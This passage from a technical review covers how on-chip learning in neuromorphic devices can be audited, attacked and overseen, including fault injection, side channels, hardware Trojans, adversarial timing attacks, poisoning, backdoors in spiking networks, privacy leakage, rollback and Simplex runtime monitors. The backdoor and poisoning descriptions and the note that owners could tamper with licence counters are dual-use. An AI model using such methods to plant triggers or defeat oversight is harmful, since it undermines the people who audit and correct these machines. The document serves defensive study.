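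A more basic weakness is that the ratio treats all weights as equally important. Suppose a delivery robot's network has 1,000,000 weights, and the robot brakes when the weighted sum of one neuron's inputs exceeds 5. That neuron has 500 inputs, each with a weight of 0.06. When a cyclist appears, 100 of the inputs are active, so the sum is 6 and the robot brakes. Learning then lowers all 500 weights to 0.045. The sum falls to 4.5 and the robot no longer brakes for cyclists, yet the ratio is only 500/1,000,000, or 0.0005.

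Suppose instead that a separate layer names objects by choosing the neuron with the largest sum, and that braking does not depend on this layer. Learning raises all 300,000 of the layer's weights by 1%, from 0.05 to 0.0505. Every sum rises by 1%, so the same neuron still has the largest sum and the robot's behaviour does not change. The ratio is 0.3, 600 times as high as in the dangerous case.

| Change | Weight-change ratio | Combined size of the changes | Effect |
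|---|---|---|---|
| 500 braking weights fall by 0.015 each | 0.0005 | 0.34 | The robot stops braking for cyclists |
| 300,000 naming weights rise by 0.0005 each | 0.3 | 0.27 | None |

The combined size in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is a better measure than the ratio because tiny adjustments barely affect it. But it is still nearly equal for the two changes, because it doesn't depend on what each weight does. Reporting the ratio separately for each neuron would help more, since the braking neuron would then have a ratio of 1, but the manufacturer would still have to know in advance which neurons were critical.

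A behavioural measure tests the effect directly. The device stores a set of standard situations, runs them with learning switched off, and counts how many answers differ from those of the approved network. In this example, a few pictures of cyclists would expose the problem. If the device passes all 300 situations in a set chosen at random from those it will encounter, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1% of them. Detecting rarer failures would require a larger set, or one that deliberately included the most dangerous cases.

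Such a test could take little time and energy on neuromorphic hardware. The Loihi 2 learner takes 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules to answer and learn from one example, so 300 examples would take about a tenth of a second and 15 millijoules. Storing them as 1,280-byte patterns would require another 384 kilobytes. The manufacturer should change some of the situations from time to time, because a device could learn to pass a fixed test without becoming safer. The weight-change ratio could trigger extra tests between the scheduled ones.

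### What efficiency benchmarks measure

Kashif and colleagues also suggest building audits on NeuroBench, a set of tests that a group of universities and companies proposed in 2023. Before then, developers of neuromorphic chips chose their own tasks and reported results in different units. According to Kashif and colleagues, NeuroBench sets common tasks, includes spiking and conventional networks, and measures accuracy, response time, power and energy per example. Its open reference code lets other laboratories repeat the measurements.

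This makes it easier to check a seller's claims about battery life or speed. Kashif and colleagues want regulators to go further and require manufacturers to publish how much energy each chip uses per answer. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for a graphics processor of similar accuracy. But a chip that uses very little energy can still give a dangerous answer. For example, a robot may mistake a cyclist for a signpost without using any extra energy.

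NeuroBench's accuracy scores are more relevant to safety, but an average can hide a few serious failures, as Dikmen found with the speech classifier. The benchmark could become more useful for learning devices if its continual-learning tasks also measured the worst loss of an old skill and how often the system made the most dangerous mistakes. Laboratories could measure these in the same runs as the energy figures.

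## How can faults and attackers alter or extract what the machine has learned?

An auditor who reads a learning device's weights still has to find out what set them. The cause may be ordinary learning, a memory fault, or a person who fed the device false examples. The weights may also hold private information that an attacker can extract.

Sorrentino and colleagues reviewed research on these threats up to June 2026. The table sorts the threats into six groups and adds some physical tests from outside their review.

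| Threat | Example | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Device faults and drift | A flipped memory bit changes a weight | Radiation tests of Loihi and of a learning design on an FPGA |
| Physical leakage | Power use reveals which neurons fire | Measurements on an FPGA and one prototype chip |
| Tampering in manufacture | A hidden circuit silences some neurons | One test on an FPGA |
| Misleading inputs | Small timing changes cause a wrong answer | One defence tested on Akida |
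| Corrupted learning | False examples change the weights | Software tests only |
| Extraction of private data | An attacker finds out whose data trained the network | Software tests only |

An FPGA is a general-purpose chip that engineers can configure to imitate other circuits. Running a design on one is more realistic than simulating it, but an FPGA is not the chip that a customer would buy.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Sorrentino and colleagues compare 11 representative hardware studies, of which nine relied on simulation or calculation, one used a prototype chip, and one used an FPGA. Of the 13 software studies they compare, only one clearly includes physical measurements, also on an FPGA. An attack that works in simulation may fail on a fabricated chip because of noise or heat, but the chip may also have weaknesses that the simulation left out.

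### Faults without an attacker

Cosmic rays flip bits in memory, and circuits change as they age. *SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024) presents software that simulates such faults in a spiking network. A user can silence a neuron, make it fire constantly, shift its threshold, cut a connection or flip a bit in a weight, and check whether the network's output is still correct.

A bit flip changes a weight $w$ to

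$$\hat w = Q^{-1}\big(Q(w) \oplus 2^b\big).$$

$Q$ converts the weight to the binary number the chip stores, $\oplus\,2^b$ flips bit $b$, and $Q^{-1}$ converts the result back. Suppose a chip stores the weight of 0.5 from the earlier example in 8 bits that cover the range from −1 to just under 1. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight to about 0.508, and the example neuron still fires at step 4. Flipping the highest bit changes it to −0.5, so the neuron never fires.

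According to Spyrou and colleagues, most faults are harmless because their effect never reaches the output or the answer stays correct, but a few are critical. They suggest using simulations to find a small set of inputs that exposes the critical faults. A manufacturer could run these inputs in the factory, and the device could run them again when idle.

Comparing a device's answers to stored inputs with the expected answers suits functional safety testing, which checks that a machine stays safe when its parts fail. This comparison is harder to apply to a device that learns, because its correct answers may change. If the device gives a new answer to a stored input, either a neuron has failed or the device has learned something. The manufacturer therefore needs test inputs whose answers should never change, such as a person standing in front of a robot.

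Checking the weights directly has a similar problem. The maker of a frozen device can store a checksum, a short number calculated from all the weights, and have the device recalculate it every hour. A flipped bit would make the two numbers differ. In a learning device, every legitimate update also changes the checksum, so the chip has to replace the stored number each time. Comparing checksums would then detect bits that flip between updates, but not a harmful update.

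SpikeFI also assumes that neurons and connections fail independently. Many digital chips use one circuit to update many neurons in turn, so a single fault could affect all of them. A manufacturer would have to add these shared faults to the simulation before relying on it for a safety case.

Protecting every part of a network takes many resources, but a designer can concentrate on the most important parts. Sorrentino and colleagues describe an approach that keeps three copies of each output neuron and takes a majority vote. In two test networks, the output neurons made up only 0.57% and 0.04% of the total. The hidden layers used less resource-intensive methods to detect and recover from faults. The evaluation used software models, so the full resource overhead on a chip is unknown.

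### Can learning repair a damaged network?

In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) tested a learning network under radiation. They configured an FPGA as ODIN, an open-source spiking processor with on-chip learning, and exposed it to a neutron beam while it classified handwritten digits. The beam delivered over four million neutrons per square centimetre each second, to fit years of exposure into hours.

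The beam flipped 492 bits in the synaptic memory in about seven hours with learning switched off. The task used only 10,240 of the memory's 262,144 bits, so one of the bits it used flipped roughly every 20 minutes. Accuracy stayed near 82% in runs of 20 to 22 minutes, both with and without learning. This is only mildly reassuring, because each run would have added about one flip in the bits the task used.

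Nijsink and colleagues also made six runs of about four hours with learning switched on. In two of these runs, accuracy fell suddenly and sharply, and the team suspects faults outside the synaptic memory. They had no beam time for equally long runs without learning, so the experiment cannot show whether learning contributed to these failures or merely did not prevent them.

The evidence that learning helps comes from simulations based on the measured rate of bit flips. When the networks took the equivalent of 20 hours in the beam between rounds of learning, the learning and frozen networks performed similarly. At 120 hours, or about 365 relevant flips, the learning network tended to stay more accurate after several rounds. The learning circuits took 21% more logic on the FPGA, whereas keeping three copies of the memory would have tripled its size.

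Learning may therefore suit a spacecraft that nobody can repair. But the comparison left out a simpler option for a frozen device, which is to reload its approved weights from protected storage. Reloading would restore the approved behaviour exactly, while learning might recover the accuracy with different weights, and a safety certificate for the original weights would then no longer apply.

Memristor arrays are also vulnerable because writing to one memristor heats its neighbours. In one simulated attack that Sorrentino and colleagues describe, fewer than 10,000 repeated writes flipped 70% of the targeted cells. A chip that rewrote the same weight ten times a second would reach 10,000 writes in about 17 minutes. Ordinary learning uses different pulses from this attack and may never cause such flips, but manufacturers should test whether it does before selling a memristor device that learns.

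### Leakage and tampering

Neuromorphic chips work mostly when signals arrive, so their power use depends on the data, and someone who can measure it may learn something about what the chip is processing. Sorrentino and colleagues describe an FPGA experiment in which power measurements revealed how many neurons were firing and gave clues about whether weights were positive or negative. In a simulation of an analogue accelerator, researchers reconstructed medical scans from the power signal even with 20% noise.

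Designers can hide the signal by making the chip's power use more even, but this may cancel out the energy saving. In simulations of one digital accelerator, a moderate defence used 90% more energy and a stronger one used 356% more. A defence for another type of memory added only 0.2% to the energy used when writing data, so the extra energy depends greatly on the hardware. A door sensor may need such protection more than a heart implant does, because an attacker can reach the sensor's power supply more easily.

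An attacker in the supply chain could instead add a hidden malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, to the chip before anyone buys it. In one simulation, a Trojan that took up less than 0.5% of the chip's area let an attacker recover more than 90% of the weights. Another Trojan, tested on an FPGA, responded only to a particular pattern of spikes and added 0.14% to the logic.

Analogue hardware makes Trojans harder to find because an inspector who measures a neuron with an unusual threshold can't easily tell sabotage from normal variation between devices. Sorrentino and colleagues also describe simulations in which small manufacturing changes caused errors mainly on particular handwritten digits. An acceptance test that reported only average accuracy could miss these errors.

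### When a misleading input becomes a lasting change

Attackers can also fool a network without touching the hardware, by changing its inputs slightly. For a spiking network, the change may affect only the timing of spikes. Some attacks leave the answer correct but waste energy. In one study in the survey, altered inputs made the network produce 1.7 to 2.5 times as many spikes and use 1.4 to 2.2 times as much energy. Under constant attack, a sensor with a 17-month battery life might last only 8 to 12 months.

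If someone puts a misleading sticker on a road sign, a robot with frozen weights may misread the sign, but only while the sticker is in view. A robot that learns from the altered sign may go on to misread other signs, even after someone removes the sticker. The attack could therefore harm people who were never near the original sign.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a network moves a stored pattern 5% of the way towards each input that it accepts as a match. Twenty misleading inputs would then move the approved pattern $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of the way towards the attacker's. A dirty camera lens could cause the same drift by accident. A cap on the total change, like the one that keeps a certificate valid, would limit the drift.

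How long the damage from a false label lasts depends on the learning method. The Loihi 2 object learner never alters its stored examples, so a mislabeled one could stay in memory indefinitely, but an engineer who identified it could remove the neuron that stores it and keep the rest. In a network that keeps adjusting shared weights, later correct examples may gradually undo the damage, but an engineer cannot remove the error separately because the same weights also store what the network learned correctly.

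Learning from very few examples, as Akida does, increases the risk. If an owner provides five samples of a command word and one is false, the attacker controls 20% of the training data for that word. A few false examples do much less harm when a developer trains a network on 50,000.

An attacker may also use a backdoor attack, which teaches a network to misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger. Sorrentino and colleagues report software tests in which backdoors in spiking networks worked up to 100% of the time with little loss of normal accuracy. An inspector would probably miss the backdoor because ordinary test inputs would not contain the trigger. A tamper-evident log of updates could help establish when the device learned the trigger, but would not reveal the trigger in advance.

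There is little direct evidence on corrupted learning. The poisoning study in the survey's comparison used two sets of small, simple images and ran in software. Sorrentino and colleagues also discuss an analysis of attacks on chips that learn while in use, which proposes checking inputs, adding noise to hide power signals and duplicating some circuits. These precautions are sensible, but a larger network on a moving drone could respond quite differently from a small image classifier.

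### A defence tested on a commercial chip

*Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (Kaczmarek, 2026) tested defences against misleading inputs on Akida's AKD1000. The network checked simulated camera and motion data from a lunar rover for signs of trouble, such as mechanical failure. An attack succeeded if it made the network classify a fault as normal.

Kaczmarek used two kinds of disturbance. In the gradient-based attack, the attacker knows the network and calculates which small input changes are most likely to cause an error. The timing disturbance delays input spikes by random amounts of up to 3 milliseconds. Kaczmarek then added three defences one at a time.

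The input defence treats incoming spikes as uncertain evidence for several possible patterns. After each observation, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a revised probability $r$ for each pattern. The defence then moves its current belief $b$ only part of the way towards $r$:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \eta\,(r - b).$$

The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the belief moves. Suppose two patterns start with a probability of 0.5 each, $\eta$ is 0.2, and a delayed spike fits the wrong pattern three times as well as the right one. Bayes' rule alone would raise the belief in the wrong pattern to 0.75. The defence raises it only to $0.5+0.2\times(0.75-0.5)=0.55$, so a single misplaced spike has little effect.

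The neuron defence raises a neuron's threshold after it fires, then gradually lowers it again, which makes rapid bursts less effective. The learning defence slows a connection's learning when its recent updates have varied a lot.

Each result below is an average over ten runs.

| Configuration | Gradient-based attack success | Timing disturbance success | Energy per inference | Spike activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
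| No defence | 82.1% | 75.8% | 48.2 microjoules | 1.00 |
| Input defence added | 45.9% | 35.0% | 51.4 microjoules | 1.08 |
| Neuron defence also added | 32.1% | 30.2% | 49.8 microjoules | 1.02 |
| Learning defence also added | 18.7% | 25.1% | 45.1 microjoules | 0.94 |

The full defence made both kinds of disturbance much less effective and cut the network's energy use by 6.4%. Performance on undisturbed data barely changed. Kaczmarek attributes the energy saving to a fall in spikes, since Akida does most of its work when a spike arrives. A conventional processor that performs the same calculations regardless of activity would not save energy this way.

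The explanation is plausible, and energy use followed spike activity closely. But the experiment included only four configurations, and slowing the learning does not directly stop neurons from firing. It could reduce spikes by producing different weights, or save energy because the chip changes its weights less often. The experiment does not separate these effects.

The energy figure also covers only the chip. A separate host computer encoded the input, which added about 0.08 milliseconds when Kaczmarek first introduced this step. If that computer used 10 watts, the extra work would take 800 microjoules, far more than the 3.1 microjoules saved on Akida. The results for the two later configurations don't show this extra time, although both should still include the encoding. The power sensor took one reading per millisecond, while an inference took about 1.1 milliseconds, so the energy figure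 depends on averaging over many inferences.

It is also unclear how the defence ran on this chip. Putra and colleagues found that the AKD1000 can learn only in its last layer, where weights and inputs must be binary. Kaczmarek describes a network with 4-bit weights and a learning rate that varies for each connection, but does not explain how either fits these restrictions. The earlier layers may have used the 4-bit weights, and the host may have handled part of the learning.

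Kaczmarek reports no attack designed to get around the defence, and attackers who adapted to it might do better. A defence can make the standard gradient calculation misleading without making the network much harder to fool, and an attacker who knew this could calculate the changes differently. The timing disturbance was random, so an attacker who chose the delays deliberately would probably succeed more often.

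Kaczmarek also raised the limit on input changes from 0.10 to 0.15. The gradient-based attack then succeeded 93.5% of the time without the defence and 35.4% with it. However, the attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move an input by at most 0.10 from its starting point. It could have used the higher limit if it started from a randomly altered input, which is common, but Kaczmarek does not mention doing this.

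Kaczmarek worked alone and used a single self-made dataset. The experiment is still valuable because it used a commercial chip, but another laboratory would need to reproduce the result before a manufacturer relied on it. The test measured immediate errors but did not check whether the network still behaved correctly after the attack, so it provides little evidence that the learning defence prevents lasting damage.

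### Do spiking networks protect private data?

In membership inference, attackers try to work out whether a particular example was in a network's training data. If a hospital trained a network only on scans from patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's scan was included would reveal their diagnosis. In model inversion, attackers try to reconstruct what the training data looked like.

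Early results suggested that spiking networks leak less about their training data than conventional ones. *Are Neuromorphic Architectures Inherently Privacy-preserving?* (2024) compared the two using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Later work used stronger attacks and different data. In *Membership Privacy Evaluation in Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Abad and colleagues (2024) tried eight attacks. In *On the Privacy Risks of Spiking Neural Networks*, Guan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) improved an existing attack by randomly hiding parts of the input. Poursiami, Moshruba and Parsa (2025) tested model inversion in *Do Spikes Protect Privacy?*

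| Study and data | Measure of attack success | Spiking network | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Neuromorphic Architectures Inherently Privacy-preserving?*, photos in 10 categories | AUC | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| The same study, photos in 100 categories | AUC | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Guan and colleagues, photos in 100 categories | AUC | 0.78, or 0.81 with the improved attack | 0.83 |
| Li and colleagues, photos in 10 categories | Accuracy, where guessing scores 50% | 69.4% | 72.9% |
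| Li and colleagues, event-camera version of such photos | Accuracy, where guessing scores 50% | 92.8% | 84.3% |
| Poursiami and colleagues, faces | Reconstructions that the network recognised | 49.2% | 97.5% |
| Poursiami and colleagues, handwritten digits | Reconstructions that the network recognised | 70% | 100% |

The advantage of spiking networks almost disappeared under the improved attack and reversed on the event-camera data. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting, which occurs when a network does much better on its training data than on new data. That gap in accuracy was 50.6 percentage points for the spiking network and 42.1 for the conventional one. A household device that learns from a few examples may overfit in the same way, so a spiking network may not keep those examples private.

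How a spiking network is trained also affects how much it leaks. Guan and colleagues made the spiking network in the table by converting a conventional network and training it further. Another, which they trained as a spiking network from the start, was more accurate, but the attack on it had an AUC of only 0.60, or 0.62 in its improved form. Their converted networks also leaked more when they processed an image over more time steps.

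In *Characterizing Privacy Leakage in Spiking Neural Networks*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) tried to identify which features of these networks reduce leakage. Encoding inputs as bursts of spikes reduced leakage but also accuracy. Adding random noise did not reproduce the privacy benefit. A more complex neuron that adapts to its recent activity reduced leakage without losing accuracy, and networks trained by an evolutionary method leaked almost nothing to the attack used. They conclude that privacy depends on the timing, neurons and training method, and that using spikes does not guarantee it.

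In their inversion tests, Poursiami and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if the attacked network assigned it to the right person, which does not mean that a human would recognise the face. They also gave the attacker only the network's answers. *BrainLeaks* (2024) developed attacks that use the network's internal details, which a thief could obtain by reading the weights from a stolen device. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, these attacks recovered recognisable patterns from spiking networks, though somewhat less well than from conventional ones.

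Some devices use federated learning, in which they send a server weight updates instead of their recordings. *Privacy in Federated Learning with Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) found that attackers reconstructed much poorer images from a spiking network's training signals than from a conventional network's. But the networks tested had random starting weights, so a device that has been learning for months might leak more or less.

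### Copying the network

An attacker may also want to copy the whole network, to avoid paying for it or to search for weaknesses in private. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, trained copies using only the target network's outputs for about 100,000 queries. On random images, copies of spiking networks agreed with their targets 38% less often than copies of conventional networks did. Inputs designed on the copies to force a particular wrong answer also worked 54% less often against spiking targets than against conventional ones.

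Most of this protection came from randomness in how the network converted images into spikes, which meant the same image could receive different answers. On random images, the network trained on handwritten digits gave its most common answer only 63.6% of the time, so even a perfect copy could agree with it no more often than that. After allowing for this randomness, the average difference in agreement fell from 38% to 8%. An attacker who submitted each image five times and took the most common answer could make misleading inputs work as well as they did against a conventional network, at least for the digits.

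A device with an event camera may lack even this protection, because the camera produces spikes directly and the device doesn't need to generate them at random. Thermal and electrical noise in an analogue chip might offer similar protection, but repeated questions would help an attacker there too.

### What an event camera reveals

Event cameras seem more private because they do not take ordinary pictures. Each pixel sends a positive event when its brightness rises by a set proportion and a negative event when it falls by the same proportion. If $C$ is the size of this step on a logarithmic scale, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative events so far, then

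$$\ln I(t) - \ln I(0) \approx C\,(N_+ - N_-).$$

$I(t)$ is the brightness at time $t$. With $C=0.15$, a pixel that has sent ten positive events and four negative ones is now about $e^{0.9}\approx2.5$ times as bright as at the start. Software can repeat this calculation for every pixel to form an approximate picture. The picture may be poor because the starting brightness is unknown and errors accumulate.

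A fixed event camera in a living room records little of the furniture but captures the outline of anyone who moves. On a drone, the camera's movement triggers events at edges throughout the scene, so it may capture much more of the room. An owner should therefore treat stored events as recordings of people, even though they do not look like video.

An attacker can also learn something about event-camera data from a trained network, even after the device has deleted the events. Sorrentino and colleagues report that BrainLeaks recovered recognisable patterns from a network trained on hand gestures. These patterns represented types of gesture, so they do not show that an attacker could recover a particular person's face.

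### Is it still better to keep data on the device?

Keeping data on the device usually improves privacy, because it avoids collecting many people's recordings in one place. An attacker who breaks into a company's server might obtain every customer's data, while one who steals a robot gets data from a single household. But the thief can query the robot as often as they like, without the monitoring a cloud service could use to detect an attack.

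An attacker could extract what some devices have learned simply by reading their weights. In the Loihi 2 object learner, for example, the weights hold 1,280 numbers describing each stored view, though turning them back into an image would take further work. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by encrypting the weights and making them hard to read from outside, but authorised auditors should still have access.

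The owner also needs a reliable way to erase what the device has learned before selling it, especially where data-protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. Overwriting the weights may not remove every trace. Sorrentino and colleagues describe tests on several commercial devices in which data stored for a long time had aged the SRAM memory cells unevenly, and an attacker could recover some of it when the memory was next switched on. The tests did not include neuromorphic chips, but Akida also stores its weights in SRAM, and a weight that stays unchanged for years could leave a similar trace.

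## How can people supervise, stop and reverse the learning?

A person can supervise a learning machine by approving each action or each change to what it has learned. Approving actions suits a surgical robot that waits for a doctor's confirmation, but not a drone that corrects its balance hundreds of times a second. Changes are often easier to supervise, because the machine can keep using its old weights while someone examines the new ones.

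### Which decisions can wait for a person?

People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer if they have to work out what is happening. Vitale, Renner and colleagues (2021), in *Event-driven Vision and Control for UAVs on a Neuromorphic Chip*, tested a two-rotor drone that carried first-generation Loihi chips and could turn only about a single axis. The hardware estimated the drone's angle from camera signals in 250 microseconds, and the motors received a new command every millisecond. The drone would have issued about 250 commands before a person could react to one. The Akida chip that Kaczmarek tested took 1.1 to 1.2 milliseconds per answer.

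Ordinary processors cause the same problem. The conventional controller in Vitale and colleagues' experiment also sent a command every millisecond, and the drone took 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond to either controller.

Even a person who notices the danger immediately may be too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft ordered the student to recover three times, as the F-16 passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, probably within about four seconds, but the student could not respond. At about the time of the third call, an automatic system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

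Weight updates also happen too fast for a person to approve one by one, since the Loihi 2 object learner completes one in 0.33 milliseconds. But a person can review many updates together if the machine does not need them immediately. A household robot that encountered five new objects could store what it learned about them separately until its owner checked their pictures and labels that evening. The owner would also need to see which of the robot's earlier answers had changed.

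A robot that has to compensate for damage must learn immediately, so its operator can only approve the learning in advance, for example by setting the largest correction the robot may apply.

### Locking the learning

A learning lock prevents changes to the weights while the network keeps running. Akida's software can already switch learning off, but an attacker who controls the software could switch it back on. A hardware lock would block writes to the weight memory until someone flipped a physical switch or sent an authorised command.

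The chip needs separate write controls for weights and membrane potentials, because a spiking network cannot run if its potentials are frozen. A lock on learning has to cover the weights and anything else that learning can change, such as thresholds and the unused neurons that the Loihi 2 learner uses to store new memories. On a memristor array, a lock can stop the electrical pulses that rewrite weights, but the weights may still drift.

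Researchers have often switched learning off on physical chips. Wunderlich and colleagues did so before testing their Pong player, and Nijsink and colleagues under a neutron beam. Both teams wanted to measure the effect of learning, and neither tested whether an operator could safely lock a machine while it was moving or whether an attacker could defeat the lock.

### Signed checkpoints and rollback

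A checkpoint is a saved copy of an approved network. It must include the weights, thresholds, learning rates and any other settings that affect behaviour. The manufacturer signs the file with a secret key, and the device uses a matching public key to check that nobody has altered it. To roll back, the device stops acting or hands over to another controller, loads the checkpoint, checks the signature and runs standard tests before it resumes.

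*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar use of signatures for licences that would let data-centre chips do a limited amount of work. Each licence would name one chip and have a higher number than the last, so an owner could not use it on another chip or more than once.

A manufacturer could protect checkpoints in the same way, but rejecting old numbers would also block rollback. The manufacturer could instead sign a new order naming the old checkpoint and give that order a new number. An attacker could not reuse an earlier order to restore a version with a known weakness. A device that works without a connection would need at least one such order before deployment.

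Rollback also removes useful learning. A robot restored to last month's weights loses a false label it has learned since then, but also every correct one. Akida and Loihi 2 both let engineers reload saved weights, but neither Vitale and colleagues nor the other teams that tested learning on Loihi chips reported trying rollback as a safety measure.

### Why rollback is harder on analogue devices

Kashif and colleagues write that on-chip updates are inherently difficult to record, freeze or reproduce, which is true mainly of analogue chips.

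Suppose an analogue neuron has 100 active inputs, each with a weight of 0.05, so their sum is 5.0. The neuron fires because its threshold is 4.9. Over six months the circuit ages and the threshold rises to 5.1. Learning gradually raises the weights to 0.052, which brings the sum to 5.2, so the neuron still fires. If an engineer then restores the original weights exactly, the sum returns to 5.0 and the neuron stops firing, because the rollback has removed the learning that compensated for the ageing.

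Memristors can't be written exactly, so a rollback restores their weights with some error. If each restored weight has an independent random error of 5%, the errors mostly cancel, and the sum of 100 inputs is typically off by only about 0.5%. But errors don't cancel if every device shifts in the same direction. Engineers therefore need to recalibrate and retest an analogue chip after a rollback, which may take too long if the machine is moving.

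### Letting a shadow copy learn

A shadow copy of the network receives the same inputs as the active one and learns from them, but cannot control the motors. At set times, the device runs both networks on the same test situations. If the shadow does well enough, the device switches to it and keeps the old network as a checkpoint.

The chip needs room for two versions of every part that can learn. The Loihi 2 learner would need another 384 kilobytes for its memories, while both versions could share the frozen image network. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has only 512 neurons, so each version could use at most 256. Neurons on an analogue chip like this may behave differently even with the same weights, so the device should connect the tested shadow neurons to the motors instead of copying their weights to other neurons.

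Shadow learning works well for recognising objects, since the network's answer does not change which object is in front of the camera. It suits control much less well. Suppose a damaged drone leans to the left and the shadow learns to push right. The push never reaches the motors, so the drone keeps leaning and the shadow learns to push harder. When the shadow takes over, it may throw the drone to the right. A designer can limit the correction or train the shadow in a simulation, but the simulation has to represent the damage correctly.

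None of the Loihi teams reported using a shadow copy. Marchisio and Shafique's survey lists backdoors, benchmarks, scaling and fitting networks to hardware as open problems, but not ways to stop or reverse learning.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

A runtime monitor can let engineers use a network that learns continuously without having to trust it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the Simplex design, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks the machine's state and switches to a simple, safe controller when necessary. Engineers verify the monitor and the safe controller, neither of which learns. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat this verification when the main controller changes, which is a major advantage if it changes every millisecond.

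The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can save it. For a drone that flies towards a wall at speed $v$, the stopping distance is

$$D = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $t$ is the delay before braking starts and $a$ is the deceleration. If the delay is 0.15 seconds and the drone can slow by 4 metres per second every second, it can stop within 8 metres from at most 7.4 metres per second. The monitor must prevent it from going faster than this at that distance. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) applies the same idea to individual actions: the safe controller takes over if the next action could lead to a state from which it might not recover.

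Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, tested the design on a real four-legged robot that learned as it walked. They combined measurements such as height, speed and direction into one number, which was 0 at the target state and 1 at the edge of the safe region:

$$V = \mathbf{s}^{\top} P\,\mathbf{s}.$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ contains the measured deviations from the target, and $P$ sets the weight of each one. When $V$ reached 0.65, a controller based on a physical model of the robot took over for ten control steps. The learning network also trained on this controller's actions as examples of what it should have done.

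A network trained only in simulation broke the safety limits on the real robot, and so did one that kept learning on the robot without a backup. The robot with the backup stayed within the limits even in its first 15-second run. After 20 runs, five minutes in total, the team switched off the backup and the robot still walked safely. Cao and colleagues used a desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor, not a neuromorphic chip. A monitor that needed such a computer would cancel out any energy saving from neuromorphic hardware, but a simple check of speed and distance could run on a small microcontroller.

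The monitor must also keep working if the learning chip fails. Nesti and colleagues put the learning software and the safety functions in two isolated parts of one computer, and tested this setup on a pendulum and a small rover. They warn that a machine can become unstable if it keeps switching between controllers, and that communication between the two parts adds delay. On Vitale and colleagues' drone, a small conventional computer already passed commands from Loihi to the motors, so an engineer could have put a monitor on that computer.

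The aviation standard for such designs is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe in advance. The function need not meet traditional aerospace standards, but the assurance components must be as reliable as the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the US aviation regulator and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind a revision of the standard.

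The closest neuromorphic examples monitor circuit ageing and weight changes rather than the machine's behaviour, so they would not detect a drone flying too fast towards a wall. *Dynamic Reliability Management in Neuromorphic Computing* (2021) describes a manager that counts spikes to estimate how quickly neuron circuits are ageing, so it can reduce the strain on them. Kaczmarek's learning defence on Akida reacts only to erratic weight changes.

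### Logs, licences and energy limits

A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect whether someone has changed the record of what a device learned. For each new record $r_n$, the device calculates a short code

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n),$$

where $H$ is a function that gives a completely different result if any part of its input changes. Altering an old record therefore changes every later code. An attacker could still delete the newest records or recalculate the whole chain, so the device has to sign the latest code inside protected memory or send it to someone else. The log also cannot correct false information from a faulty sensor, and it does nothing to stop bad learning.

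Kashif and colleagues propose storing such logs in secure areas on the chip, setting a fixed limit on energy use, and restricting devices whose weight-change ratio rises too high. They did not test any of these proposals.

An energy limit is a poor way to control learning. The few weight changes that made the earlier delivery robot stop braking for cyclists would have used very little energy. A drone's chip could also reach its limit just as an obstacle caused a surge of camera signals, when the drone most needed the chip to work.

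O'Gara and colleagues propose a more precise model, in which chips have licences. The chips would count operations, clock cycles or some other measure of work, then slow down or stop when the licence ran out. A neuromorphic chip could instead count weight updates and stop only the learning. They designed the scheme for the large processors that companies use to train advanced AI, and they warn that owners may tamper with the counter or cut the power to defeat it. A drone's owner could do the same. The drone would also need enough updates on its licence to deal with an emergency.

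### An inspection drone with a damaged rotor

Suppose a drone inspects an offshore wind turbine and loses contact with its operator for 40 minutes. Ten minutes in, debris damages a rotor. The drone starts to lean, and on-chip learning gradually adds thrust on the weak side. By the time contact returns, the motors will have received about 1.8 million more commands.

The learning in this example resembles Vitale and colleagues' experiment. They attached a 125-gram weight to one arm of their drone. Without learning, the drone leaned about 20 degrees away from its target. Neurons on the Loihi chip added up the error over time, and when the total passed a threshold, the chip changed the synaptic weights that supplied a correction. The average error, including the time spent moving to the target, was 7 to 16 degrees with learning and 20 to 22 degrees without it.

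The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the controller without learning ran on a conventional processor and lacked the integral term that industrial controllers use to remove lasting errors. A standard controller with that term might have done just as well with all its weights locked.

A simple formula shows what happens if the operator or an automatic rule intervenes. The drone stops turning when its controller's push balances the remaining disturbance:

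$$K_p\,\theta = d - c.$$

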